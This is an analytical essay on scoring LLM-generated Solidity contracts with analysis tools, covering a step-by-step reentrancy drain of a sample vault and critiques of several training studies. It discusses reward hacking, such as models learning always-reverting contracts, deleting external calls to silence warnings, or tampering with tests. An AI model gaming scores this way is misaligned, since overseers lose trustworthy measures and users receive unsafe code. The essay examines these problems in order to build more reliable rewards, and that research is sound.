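# Static analysis, symbolic execution, formal verification and invariant fuzzing as rewards for generating Solidity smart contracts

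## What would a reward for generated smart contracts have to measure?

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in sync. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for such programs. According to ethereum.org's *Introduction to smart contracts*, an Ethereum contract has functions, stored data (its state), an address, and a balance in ether, Ethereum's currency. Nobody operates the contract after deployment. Each transaction a user sends to it runs one of its functions, and neither the user nor the contract can undo a completed transaction. Anyone can deploy a contract, and any contract can call another's functions.

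Programmers write most Ethereum contracts in Solidity, a language that looks somewhat like JavaScript. A compiler turns the source into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. Each instruction costs a small fee, called gas. The newest version in Solidity's *All release posts* is 0.8.36, from July 2026.

Developers who want a large language model to write better Solidity need a way to score its code. People can rate the code, unit tests can run it on a few prepared inputs, or the analysis tools that security auditors use can check it for faults. A tool-based reward is a score that a program computes from the output of such a tool, for use in training or in choosing among a model's outputs. Whether it is a good score depends on what can go wrong with a contract, including some unusual kinds of failure.

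### Calls, reverts and the price of a bug

When one contract calls another, the call runs inside the transaction already under way, and the calling contract waits until the other one returns. Sending ether works the same way. If the receiving address holds a contract, the transfer runs that contract's code, which a stranger may have written. *Expressions and Control Structures*, in the Solidity documentation, warns that the called contract "may potentially do just about anything", including calling back into the contract that called it.

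When a condition in a `require` statement is false, or a calculation overflows, the call reverts, and the EVM undoes every state change that the call and its sub-calls made. The error normally passes up to the caller, which also reverts. The low-level function `call`, which programmers use to send ether, instead returns `false` on failure, and the programmer must check for this.

A revert helps only while the transaction is still running. If a faulty contract pays out the wrong sum and the transaction completes, the money is gone and the fault remains for the next caller. Developers usually cannot patch deployed code, according to ethereum.org's guide *Smart contract security*. Some split a contract into a fixed part that holds the data and a replaceable part that holds the logic. But replacing the logic often requires approval from several parties, and an attacker may be able to exploit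 the fault in a single transaction before they approve the change.

Two recent cases illustrate the stakes. TranchePool, a lending pool on the Avalanche blockchain, lost about $1.01 million in October 2026. According to the security firm SlowMist, the pool wrongly counted a scheduled repayment as received when the date rolled over, and an attacker drew the same credit a second time. Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, held about $491 million when researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that some of its cryptography was no longer safe. Molly White reported in *Assume it's cooked* that nobody can change the contracts, so the Foundation could only advise users to withdraw. The flaw was in the cryptography rather than the Solidity code, but a bug in that code would have left users in the same position.

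### A small vault and how to drain it

The following contract, the vault, holds ether for its users. It closely resembles the teaching example in *Smart contract security* but uses current syntax, and it contains a well-known bug.

```solidity
// SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT
pragma solidity ^0.8.0;

contract Vault {
    mapping(address => uint256) public balances;

    function deposit() public payable {
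        balances[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }

    function withdrawAll() public {
        uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
        (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
        require(ok);
        balances[msg.sender] = 0;
    }
}
```

The mapping `balances` records how much ether each address may take out of the vault. `msg.sender` is the caller's address, and `msg.value` is the amount of ether sent with the call. `withdrawAll` reads the caller's balance, sends that much ether, checks that the transfer worked, and only then sets the balance to zero.

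Suppose Alice has deposited 3 ether and Bob has deposited 1. An attacker writes a contract whose receiving function calls `withdrawAll` again whenever the vault still holds at least 1 ether.

1. The attacker's contract deposits 1 ether. The vault holds 5.
2. It calls `withdrawAll`, which reads a balance of 1 and sends 1 ether. The vault holds 4, and the ledger still shows 1 for the attacker.
3. The transfer runs the attacker's receiving function, which calls `withdrawAll` a second time. This call also reads 1 and sends 1. The vault holds 3.
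4. The same thing happens three more times, until the vault holds nothing. The receiving function now stops. (A sixth payment would fail, and the revert could travel up through all the unfinished calls and cancel the theft.)
5. The five unfinished calls complete, the innermost first, and each sets the attacker's balance to zero.

The attacker put in 1 ether and took out 5. The ledger still shows 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob, but when either tries to withdraw, the transfer fails and the call reverts. This is reentrancy, an attack in which a called contract calls back before the first call has finished updating its records.

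Reentrancy is an old attack that still works. In 2016, it took ether worth $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund in the form of a contract, according to *Towards Secure and Explainable Smart Contract Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The exchange GMX lost $42 million to it in July 2025, according to *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks*, an entry in the current top ten of contract risks from OWASP, a security non-profit.

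An ordinary unit test does not reveal the bug. If the test has a user with a plain account deposit 1 ether and withdraw it, the test will pass, because a plain account has no code to run when the ether arrives. This vault would get a perfect score on a test suite with only such users.

The fix is to move the last line of `withdrawAll` above the payment. A second call then reads a balance of zero and pays out nothing, and if the payment fails, the revert restores the old balance. In this order, which Solidity's *Security Considerations* calls checks-effects-interactions, a function first checks its conditions, then updates its records, and calls other contracts last.

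Changing a few characters in the last line would also keep an attacker from taking other users' money. Suppose the programmer had written `balances[msg.sender] -= amount` and left it below the payment. Since version 0.8.0, Solidity arithmetic reverts when a result would fall below zero. The innermost call would subtract 1 from 1. The call around it would then subtract 1 from 0 and revert, cancelling its own payment and the one nested inside it. Even an attacker whose contract caught the error would finish with only its own 1 ether. Setting a balance to zero can't underflow, so under current compilers the version with `= 0` remains open to attack and can lose all its users' money.

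### What to want from the vault

A good vault must at least compile, stay solvent and pay legitimate users. It is solvent if, after any completed transaction, it holds at least as much ether as the sum of the balances in its ledger. Paying legitimate users means, for example, that a depositor with a balance of 3 ether who calls `withdrawAll` receives 3 ether.

Solvency is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the contract can reach. A solvent vault holds at least as much ether as it owes. The condition doesn't require an exact match because a contract cannot block every transfer to itself. The Solidity developers point out that someone can force ether into a contract without calling any of its functions, and a vault with this extra ether is still solvent.

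A contract can easily satisfy some of these requirements and fail the rest. Even an empty contract compiles. The vault above compiles and pays every honest user until somebody drains it. Replacing the body of `withdrawAll` with a bare `revert()` would make the vault solvent, because no ether would ever leave it, but useless. Such a contract is over-restricted, meaning that it satisfies its safety properties by rejecting calls it should accept. A score for solvency alone would rate it as highly as a correct vault.

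Yu and colleagues, who trained a model to write Solidity functions, similarly ask that generated code compile, be secure, and implement its description. But by "secure" they mean that the code's text contains no known vulnerability patterns. This is different from solvency, which depends on what sequences of calls can do.

Yu and colleagues' leading example shows that the categories can be hard to tell apart. They asked an existing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, for a withdrawal function that pays a developer's fee first. The model's code sent the fee, then tried to send the recipient the whole original balance. They class this as a double-payment vulnerability. But a contract can't send more ether than it holds, so if the payments exceed its balance, as they describe, the second transfer fails and the whole call reverts. The function is more likely to pay nobody, which violates the third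 requirement and only doubtfully the second.

The compiler settles the first requirement by itself. For the others there are six widely used tools:

- Slither reads the source code without running it and reports patterns that often go with faults.
- Mythril executes the bytecode with symbols in place of concrete inputs, and asks a solver whether any real input could trigger a fault.
- SMTChecker, a part of the Solidity compiler, tries to prove that the conditions in a contract's `assert` statements always hold.
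- The Certora Prover tries to prove rules that a user has written in a separate specification language.
- Echidna makes long random sequences of calls in search of one that breaks a stated invariant.
- Foundry is a development kit whose test runner handles unit tests as well as random testing of invariants.

These tools return a list of findings (a finding is one warning, true or false), a proof, or a sequence of calls that breaks a property. Some runs are inconclusive because the tool ran out of time or reached code it does not support, and has neither found a bug nor proved anything. None of these outcomes comes with a score, so someone has to assign a number to each.

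### From a score to a better generator

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection, which does not change the model. The model writes *n* candidates for the same request, the tools score them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of candidates for the same request, one scored higher than the other. Training raises the probability of the higher-scoring candidate relative to the lower-scoring one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The basic method uses only the order of the two candidates, so it treats a small difference in score the same as a large one.

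Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the scores themselves. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a model on mathematics problems. For each prompt the model writes a group of candidates, and each candidate receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for candidate *i*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to supply the baseline that GRPO gets from the group's mean. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

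Suppose a model writes four vaults. Candidate A has a syntax error. B is the vault above, which pays before it updates the ledger. C is the vault whose `withdrawAll` always reverts, and D is the repaired version. Assume for now that the tools make no mistakes. The table gives the advantages under two scores, using the standard deviation from *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size.

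| Candidate | Reward for compiling and staying solvent | Advantage | Reward for also paying users | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: does not compile | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B: open to reentrancy | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: never pays | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |

Under the first score, best-of-four selection picks C or D with equal probability. DPO gets four pairs, two of which have the useless vault C as the preferred example, and none of which ranks D above C. GRPO pushes the model towards both equally. This happens because the score leaves out something the user wanted, not because of a tool error.

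The stricter score provides no training signal when a group contains no correct vault, because all four rewards are zero, and so are all the advantages. *RePO* (2025), a later variant of GRPO, is partly meant to address this loss of signal, which is worst on tasks that are very easy or very hard for the model. Partial credit preserves some signal. With one point for each requirement met, the four candidates score 0, 2, 2 and 3, and their advantages are −1.61, +0.23, +0.23 and +1.15. Training then makes the drainable vault somewhat *more* probable, only because another candidate did not compile and lowered the group's average.

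Each of these scores is also an imprecise training signal, because the basic form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a candidate. Candidate B has one line in the wrong place, but the penalty applies to the whole contract, including the correct `deposit` function.

### When the score is wrong

Real tools produce false positives, which are findings against safe code, and false negatives, which are vulnerabilities they fail to report. The vault with the checked subtraction could easily produce a false positive because it pays before it updates its ledger. A tool that looks only at that order will flag the vault, although nobody can drain it this way.

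People who train coding models often use "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite way from security auditors. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats a passed check as the positive event, so a wrong solution that passes the tests is a false positive, whereas a security auditor would call it a false negative.

An auditor can read and dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed bug may cost millions, so it makes sense for an auditing tool to warn too often. In a training run, nobody dismisses the false alarms. Each one lowers the reward of a sound contract and pushes the model away from whatever set off the warning, and each missed bug rewards the model for a vulnerable contract. These errors don't average out like noise, because a tool that misclassifies a certain way of writing code will probably do so every time.

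A model can therefore learn these errors. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, or at its expense. The model doesn't have to intend this. If an easy-to-produce feature of a program reliably raises the reward, training will make that feature more common. Candidate C is an example, since it gets a perfect solvency score by refusing all withdrawals.

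Alibaba's Qwen Team measured reward hacking in ordinary software rather than smart contracts. Their models repaired bugs in existing projects, with a test suite as the reward, and some learned shortcuts such as looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. Across three benchmarks, the models solved 28.57% of tasks with such hacks. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how the model reached its answers, that rate fell to 0.56%, while the rate of tasks solved without hacks rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A contract generator that never touches the tools' files has fewer shortcuts available, but it can still exploit whatever the tools fail to check.

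*The Verification Horizon* also proposes three standards for a training signal that suit this case well. The signal should take little enough computation to use at scale, be faithful to what the user wants, and stay robust when a model optimises against it. The first standard is demanding because training requires so many tool runs. Yu and colleagues drew eight candidates per prompt and *DeepSeekMath* used 64, so one pass over a thousand prompts takes between 8,000 and 64,000 runs. At one second each, 64,000 runs take about 18 hours of computing. At ten minutes each, they take 444 days, which would have to be spread over many machines.

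Robustness matters less for selection than for training. Suppose that a tenth of a model's candidates are correct vaults, another twentieth are vaults that never pay, and the check passes both kinds and nothing else. If selection picks at random among the candidates that pass, a third of the contracts it delivers will be useless, whether it draws four candidates or four hundred. Training can change that proportion. Both kinds earn the same reward, so both become more common, and the mixture can drift towards whichever is easier to write, presumably the function that always reverts. The pass rate rises either way, so a held-out check, one never used in the reward, is needed to find out which kind of vault the model has learned to write.

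## What happened when tool results were used to train or select Solidity generators?

Researchers have used tool results as a reward in GRPO, to rank pairs for DPO, and as feedback to a model revising its own code. The reported gains look large, but their significance depends on whether functional tests were involved and whether researchers used the same tool to guide and evaluate the model. A model that has learned to avoid one tool's warnings will score well on that tool even if its contracts are no safer.

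### A reward made of patterns

SmartCoder-R1, the model that Yu and colleagues trained, writes single functions for existing contracts. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, and continued its pre-training, mostly on Solidity code. They then fine-tuned it on 7,998 examples in which a chain of reasoning about security comes before the finished function. Last came GRPO, with this reward:

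R = 0.3 × compiles + 0.5 × secure + 0.2 × format

Each of the reward's three parts is 0 or 1. The first depends on whether the code compiles. The second depends on regular expressions (text patterns) and static analysis scripts that check for known signs of vulnerability, such as a payment that comes before the ledger update. The third is 1 if the output has a reasoning block of at least three steps followed by a separate answer block. The reward does not test whether the function does what the prompt asked for.

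The table applies the formula to four versions of the vault's `withdrawAll`, each with well-formed reasoning. The last column gives the advantages if all four were in the same group.

| Version of `withdrawAll` | Compiles | Secure | Format | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean-looking, with a syntax error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.47 |
| Pays before updating the ledger | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.41 |
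| Empty body | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.94 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.94 |

Clean-looking code that doesn't compile scores higher than compiling code with a finding. This holds even if the finding is false, because the harmless vault with the checked subtraction would probably also get 0.5. If the security part counted only for code that compiles, the version with the syntax error would get 0.2 and rank below both. Yu and colleagues write that only compiling code can receive a high score, so they may have applied this condition, but their formula doesn't include it. The condition wouldn't affect the empty function, which gets full marks because it compiles and contains nothing to flag.

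The model does not seem to have learned to leave functions empty. Yu and colleagues tested it on 756 functions from 289 deployed contracts. GRPO lowered the share of compiling functions with a vulnerability from 18.68% to 8.60%, and raised the share of functions that compiled from 84.26% to 87.70%. The share that compiled and passed all their unit tests, which were not used in the reward, rose from 32.67% to 53.84%, whereas leaving functions empty would have lowered it.

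This is the most encouraging result in the study and the hardest to explain. Better compilation accounts for little of it, since the share of compiled functions that passed their tests rose from 39% to 61%. Each GRPO example came with a reference implementation, but the published reward formula has no term that uses it.

The security result is less certain. Yu and colleagues also trained the model with six other sets of weights, keeping the format weight at 0.2.

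| Weight on compiling | Weight on security | Vulnerability rate | Passed unit tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 19.14% | 49.21% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 16.77% | 50.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 15.66% | 54.10% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 16.02% | 49.21% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.60% | 53.84% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 13.91% | 47.09% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 15.28% | 45.90% |

They conclude that the weights need careful balancing, and that too much emphasis on security makes the code less secure. That could be right, because a model pushed harder to satisfy the patterns may find ways to do so that leave the actual fault in place. But the rate at their chosen weights is far below the rate at both neighbouring settings, and they give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so some of the difference may be luck. Their figures for the chosen setting are identical to their headline results, so the comparison apparently used the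 same 756 test functions. If they chose the weights after seeing these results, the headline result is the best of seven attempts. At the other six settings the rate was between 13.91% and 19.14%, which would mean a modest improvement on 18.68% or none.

The compilation rate stayed between 84% and 88% at all seven settings. If the formula's high score for broken code had done much damage, the compilation rate should have fallen as the security weight grew.

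The reward also failed to produce secure code without fine-tuning on reasoning first. When Yu and colleagues went straight from pre-training to GRPO, only 67.86% of the functions compiled, and 27.10% of those were vulnerable. They attribute the benefit of fine-tuning to the habit of reasoning before writing, but the fine-tuning examples had another advantage, because security experts had already checked them and corrected or removed the unsafe ones. The study doesn't include a model with pre-training alone, so it doesn't show whether GRPO made the variant without fine-tuning safer or less safe.

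Yu and colleagues graded the snippets with Slither, then manually reviewed 100 of them, starting with those that had high-severity warnings and continuing with medium-severity ones. Slither is a different tool from the scripts in the reward, though it also looks for patterns in the source. Such a review can clear false alarms, but it will hardly ever find a vulnerability that Slither missed. Yu and colleagues call the resulting rate "calibrated" but don't show how they calculated it.

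The paper's counts of vulnerable functions are also inconsistent. It reports that 87.70% of the 756 functions compiled and that 8.60% of those were vulnerable, which works out to 663 and 57 functions. But its analysis of the remaining errors counts 83 vulnerable functions, with 147 separate issues. If all 83 compiled, the rate would be 12.5%. Reentrancy is the most common issue, with 48 cases, even though the reward specifically checked for it.

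SmartCoder-R1's lead over GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, depends almost entirely on which functions counted as secure under Slither and the manual review. GPT-4.1 passed the unit tests almost as often as SmartCoder-R1, at 52.91%, but only 30.29% of its functions both passed the tests and counted as secure, compared with 50.53% for SmartCoder-R1.

The reward also scans the reasoning for vulnerability patterns, so the model's explanation may affect the score as well as its code. Depending on how the patterns work, mentioning checks-effects-interactions might raise the score, or mentioning a dangerous function might lower it. One case study by Yu and colleagues suggests that the model learned to cite security concerns that didn't apply. The task was to write a function that lets an owner give up control of a contract. SmartCoder-R1 emitted an event before changing the owner and justified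 this order as protection against reentrancy, while the competing model, DeepSeek-R1, changed the owner first. Yu and colleagues present SmartCoder-R1's order as more secure, but neither order allows reentrancy, because an event only writes to a log and calls no other contract.

### Pairs ranked by Slither and gas

In *A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used DPO instead, in a method called PrefGen. They had 16 language models write 104,640 functions and kept the 12,096 that passed all their unit tests. They used a ranking algorithm to build 6,520 preference pairs for correctness, 533 for security and 533 for gas. Slither supplied the security results, and Forge, Foundry's command-line tool for building and testing contracts, measured the gas. Because functions had to pass their tests to be kept, an empty one would rarely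 be the preferred example.

What sets PrefGen apart from ordinary DPO is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L_total = L_DPO − λ(α·R_gas + β·R_safe)

R_gas is the gas used by the rejected function minus the gas used by the chosen one. R_safe is 1 if only the chosen function is secure, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues set α and β to 1 and λ to 0.5.

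Training adjusts a model by working out how the loss would respond to a small change in each of its parameters θ. But the gas and safety figures belong to two pieces of code that already exist. They are the same whatever the parameters are, so their derivative is zero:

∇θ L_total = ∇θ L_DPO

If the chosen function uses 50,000 gas and has no serious findings, while the rejected one uses 60,000 and has one, the bracket comes to 10,001 and the loss drops by 5,000.5. The drop is the same however good the model is, so the new term as printed has no effect on training, and Slither can have influenced the model only through the choice of pairs. The code may differ from the formula. If it uses the gas and safety figures to give some pairs more weight than others, for example, they would matter. Even then, the gas difference in this example is 10,000 times the safety difference, so it would need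 rescaling.

The reported results are nonetheless much better than those of standard DPO. In the table, Pass@5 is the estimated share of problems for which at least one of five samples passes the tests. Gas@5 is the equivalent share for samples that use less gas than the reference solution, and Secure@5 is the share for samples without a high-risk finding. The last row comes from a separate experiment on how much training data PrefGen needs.

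| Training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Pass@5 | Gas@5 | Secure@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.7% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.3% | 19.8% | 42.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then standard DPO | 55.7% | 37.5% | 48.7% |
| PrefGen, main comparison | 66.7% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| PrefGen with all the data, data-size experiment | 55.7% | 37.5% | 30.5% |

The last two rows should describe the same system, but they differ on every measure, and by a factor of two on security. The last row matches standard DPO exactly on tests and gas but is 18 points lower on security. Peng and colleagues don't comment on this. They also list under 9 minutes of training for PrefGen, although they describe it as fine-tuning followed by preference training, and fine-tuning alone took 1 hour and 22 minutes. Perhaps they left out the fine-tuning time. With the extra term inactive, PrefGen's lead in the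 main comparison might come from training on the correctness, security and gas pairs together, whereas the standard DPO run trained on the gas pairs and then the security pairs.

Slither helped choose the training pairs and also produced the Secure@5 score, so there is no independent check on security. Secure@5 is also lenient, because it requires only one clean sample in five, and that sample can fail the tests.

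### The deleted callback

To show what PrefGen improves, Peng and colleagues print two versions of a token's `transfer` function. The baseline model's version checks the sender's balance, updates both balances and emits an event. Then, if the receiver is a contract, it calls a function on that contract to notify it of the transfer. A comment in the listing marks this external call as vulnerable because it comes after the state changes.

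But that order is checks-effects-interactions, so nobody can spend the same tokens twice by calling back. PrefGen's version has no announcement. The authors credit it with preventing reentrancy by following checks-effects-interactions, but the baseline also follows that order.

Removing the call prevents reentrancy through it and saves gas, but it also changes what the function does. For example, a receiving contract that credits its users when tokens arrive would no longer be notified. ERC-20, the standard for such tokens, doesn't require this notification, so for a plain token the shorter version is fine and arguably better. But warning counts and gas measurements don't show whether the user wanted the call. Only a test with a receiver that depends on the call would fail when it is removed.

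This resembles the vault that refuses all withdrawals, but is milder. A model trained to avoid warnings about external calls can learn either to put the calls in the right order or to leave them out.

### Feedback during revision

Several of the same researchers also tried a method that doesn't change the model's weights. In *SolAgent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a contract file and another revised it. After each round, Forge ran the tests, Slither scanned the code, and the revising agent received both sets of results. The loop ended when all tests passed and no critical finding remained, when it stopped making progress, or after 50 rounds. The system then returned the version with the best score. This is a form of selection, except that each candidate is a revision based on the tools' results for the previous one.

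Chen and colleagues used a benchmark of 81 files with 1,188 tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 304 tests (25.59%) when it wrote each file in one go and 765 (64.39%) with the loop. The agents couldn't open the test files, but Forge's output showed which tests had failed and where. Chen and colleagues describe no separate set of tests for the final score, so the 64.39% measures the share of tests a model can pass with repeated feedback on those same tests. The one-shot models had no such feedback.

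Most of the gain came from getting files to compile. With the loop, 77 of the 81 files compiled, compared with 32 without it. The files that compiled passed an average of 78% of their tests with the loop and 77% without it. The extra files that compiled with the loop were probably harder than the others, so the loop may have improved the logic of the code more than these averages suggest. Still, compiler error messages, which take little compute to produce and are hard to misread, seem to account for much of the gain.

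The security results were more mixed. With GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, the loop produced code with 39.77% fewer Slither findings than the human-written originals of the same files. But without any tools, the same model's code had 57.14% fewer findings than the originals, on the 26 files that compiled. Chen and colleagues point out that such code often fails its tests. They are right to be wary of the comparison, because Slither has less to flag in code that does less.

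A better test of Slither's contribution is to remove it and keep the rest of the loop. The counts of findings below cover the files that compiled in both conditions.

| Model | Findings with Slither in the loop | Findings without it | Tests passed with it | Tests passed without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 236 | 273 | 64.39% | 64.31% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 125 | 117 | 56.65% | 53.96% |
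| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 127 | 54.71% | 47.56% |

Slither's feedback lowered the number of Slither findings by 14% for one model, hardly changed it for another and raised it slightly for the third. Across all three, the total was 483 with the feedback and 517 without it, a small reduction given that the same tool
supplied the feedback and measured the result. No model passed fewer tests with Slither in the loop, so there is no sign that the models silenced warnings by removing features that the tests cover.

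Chen and colleagues also compared the round with the fewest findings for each file. By that measure, all three models had fewer findings with Slither feedback than without it (202 against 250, 80 against 101, and 89 against 120). They take this as proof that the feedback leads to more secure versions. But they chose each version by its Slither count and then reported that same count. The loop with Slither may also have run for more rounds, because it had to address critical findings as well as failed tests, and more rounds give more chances of a low count.

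The paper's example of a repair is more convincing than PrefGen's. In a game contract, each new player pays the previous "king" and replaces them. The baseline code paid the previous king before recording the new one, and the revised code reverses that order. The warning disappears and the previous king still gets paid, so no function is lost. It is less clear whether the original code was dangerous. The paper says an attacker could drain the contract, but the payment it quotes forwards only the money that arrived with the same call.

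Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the sessions from the loop that ended in fully tested contracts without serious findings. Its compilation rate tripled and its test score quadrupled, to the level of a model four times its size. However, the percentages imply that it went from one to three compiling files out of 17, and from one to four passed tests out of about 305. The comparison doesn't include Slither findings, so it doesn't show whether the contracts became more secure.

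### Training on measured gas

Gas is an easier target than security because Foundry can measure it. In *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Synthesizing Gas-Efficient Financial Derivatives Contracts*, Mridul and Seneviratne (2025) used PPO to train a small network, rather than a language model, to assemble contracts from a library of ready-made snippets. The first training phase rewarded code that compiled and applied a penalty that grew with the number of compiler errors. The second phase rewarded low gas costs. On 100 unseen deals for each of five contract types, the average gas cost was between 1.61% and 35.59% lower than after the first phase.

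The network can only pick from its library, so it can't save gas by generating a function that does nothing, but it can still take subtler shortcuts. In the main example, it reduced gas use by storing the notional amount and the dividend in 32 bits each instead of 128. The settlement function multiplies them, and Solidity does that multiplication in 32 bits too. With the example's dividend of 3,651, the product overflows for any notional amount above about 1.18 million, and the settlement then reverts under current compilers. The tests use the specific deal's figures, so they catch the overflow only if that deal's notional amount is large enough. Mridul and Seneviratne suggest adding penalties from static analysis in future work.

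### When a different tool does the grading

*SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that evaluated contracts with a different tool from the one that guided their revision. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 9,000 contracts from written requirements. It then audited them and sent back every contract with a problem of medium severity or worse, for up to two revisions. Slither scanned the contracts before and after this process but did not guide the revisions.

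The average number of security issues the auditor found per contract fell from 2.8 to 0.7, or by 75%. Slither's findings fell from 6.4 to 3.6, or by 44%. The two count different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but we would expect a larger drop in the auditor's count if part of the improvement came from satisfying the auditor's checks. A good part of the improvement still carried over to Slither, which the loop had never used. The drop was largest for missing input checks, reliance on timestamps, and variables that hide others of the same name.

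Goel and colleagues also report that when the auditor flagged a category of problem, Slither found something in the same category 79.4% of the time. The average contract had more than six findings, so some of that agreement will be chance. They never ran the contracts, so they can't say how many warnings disappeared along with a needed feature. They call this lack of execution tests the most serious gap in their work.

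Two other projects from 2026 trained Solidity generators without using tool results as a training signal. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on a curated set of contracts. It uses Slither only to check example outputs, where Slither flagged reentrancy in code written by an untrained model.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO-Sol*, used DPO but made the rejected examples themselves by planting flaws in real contracts, such as a deleted `require` statement or an internal function made public. They therefore know what they changed in each contract without running a tool, although they did not check that every change does harm. They considered feedback from compilers and tests impractical because many contracts in their collection depend on imported files, library paths or compiler versions that the collection doesn't fully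 include. The same problem affects tool-based rewards in general, since a tool that needs to compile a contract can't score one with missing parts.

Wang and colleagues' evaluation has the same limitation, because it measured only how closely the generated contracts resemble the originals. They didn't compile the contracts, test them or scan them for vulnerabilities. For the Qwen model, an overlap score called BLEU rose from 35.96 after ordinary fine-tuning to 41.26 with the full method. In the paper's example of a planted flaw, the rejected contract lacks the line that lets only the owner withdraw, so anyone can empty it. Removing that line from a contract of the collection's average length, about 1,700 tokens, would barely lower the score.

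## What does Slither detect, and how can code avoid its warnings without becoming safer?

Slither guided or graded most of the generators just described, so much of the evidence that their contracts became safer comes from its findings. A finding can disappear because the model fixed the bug, or only because the code no longer matches the pattern Slither searches for.

### From source code to findings

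The security firm Trail of Bits develops Slither as open-source software. Feist, Grieco and Groce (2019), in *Slither*, describe an analysis in three stages.

Slither starts from the abstract syntax tree, the Solidity compiler's representation of the program's structure. Code that doesn't compile has no tree, so Slither can't analyse it. A reward should treat such a run as inconclusive, because a script that only counts warnings would record zero and rate the broken code as clean. From the tree, Slither works out which contracts inherit from which and builds a control-flow graph for each function, with steps as nodes and edges showing which step can follow which.

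In the second stage, Slither translates each step into SlithIR, a simplified language with fewer than 40 instructions. SlithIR has separate instructions for different kinds of call, so a payment to an outside address looks different from a call to a helper function in the same contract. Slither also keeps a version in single-assignment form, where every assignment creates a new numbered variable. The code `x = 3; x = x + 1` becomes `x_1 = 3; x_2 = x_1 + 1`, which makes it easy to trace where each value came from. If a value could have come from several places, a φ (phi) function lists them. Other functions can change a stored variable between calls or during an external call, so Slither places a φ at the start of a function and after each external call for every stored variable that the function reads.

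The third stage computes the facts that the detectors use, such as which variables each function reads and writes, and which values depend on which others. A value that a user can influence is "tainted", and Slither follows the taint through assignments and across functions until it finds no new dependencies. It also treats any function that directly compares `msg.sender` with something as protected, meaning that only an owner can use it. Feist and colleagues concede that this heuristic makes errors in both directions. For example, a function can make this comparison without restricting who can call it.

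The detectors then search for specific problems. Trail of Bits' *Public Detectors* lists nearly a hundred, each with a severity and a confidence rating. An unprotected function that can destroy the contract is rated High on both. The lowest severities are Informational, which includes names that break Solidity's conventions, and Optimization, which covers wasted gas. A plain count of findings gives a badly named variable the same weight as a bug that can empty the vault.

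### The reentrancy detectors and the vault

Slither splits reentrancy into several detectors. These are the five on the list:

| Detector | Severity | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `reentrancy-eth` | High | Reentrancy that involves ether |
| `reentrancy-no-eth` | Medium | Reentrancy that doesn't involve ether |
| `reentrancy-benign` | Low | Reentrancy with the same effect as two calls in a row |
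| `reentrancy-events` | Low | Reentrancy that can change the order or content of logged events |
| `reentrancy-unlimited-gas` | Informational | Reentrancy through `send` or `transfer` |

Slightly simplified, the vault's `withdrawAll` looks like this in single-assignment SlithIR:

```
REF_0      <- balances_1[msg.sender]
amount_1   := REF_0
ok_1       := LOW_LEVEL_CALL msg.sender, value: amount_1
balances_2 := φ(balances_1, values set during the call)
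require(ok_1)
REF_1      <- balances_2[msg.sender]
REF_1      := 0
```

The first two lines read `balances`. The third sends ether to the caller's address with no limit on the gas the receiver can use. The φ records that `balances` may have changed during the call, and the last two lines overwrite it. Foundry now has a rule modelled on `reentrancy-eth`. Foundry's *ETH reentrancy through uncapped calls* defines the rule's condition as an ether transfer with no gas cap, followed by a write to a variable that the function read before the transfer. The vault meets this condition. The repaired version writes the variable before the call, so the finding disappears because the flaw is fixed.

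The gas limit matters because a receiver needs gas to call back. Solidity's older payment functions, `send` and `transfer`, pass on only 2,300 gas, which is too little for an attack according to *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and colleagues, 2026). Slither still reports these calls, at its lowest severity, because the amount of gas each operation uses may change.

The next table lists findings for five versions of the vault, based on the descriptions in Trail of Bits' list. It omits findings that all five share.

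| Version of `withdrawAll` | `reentrancy-eth` (High) | `locked-ether` (Medium) | `low-level-calls` (Informational) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays, then sets the balance to zero | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
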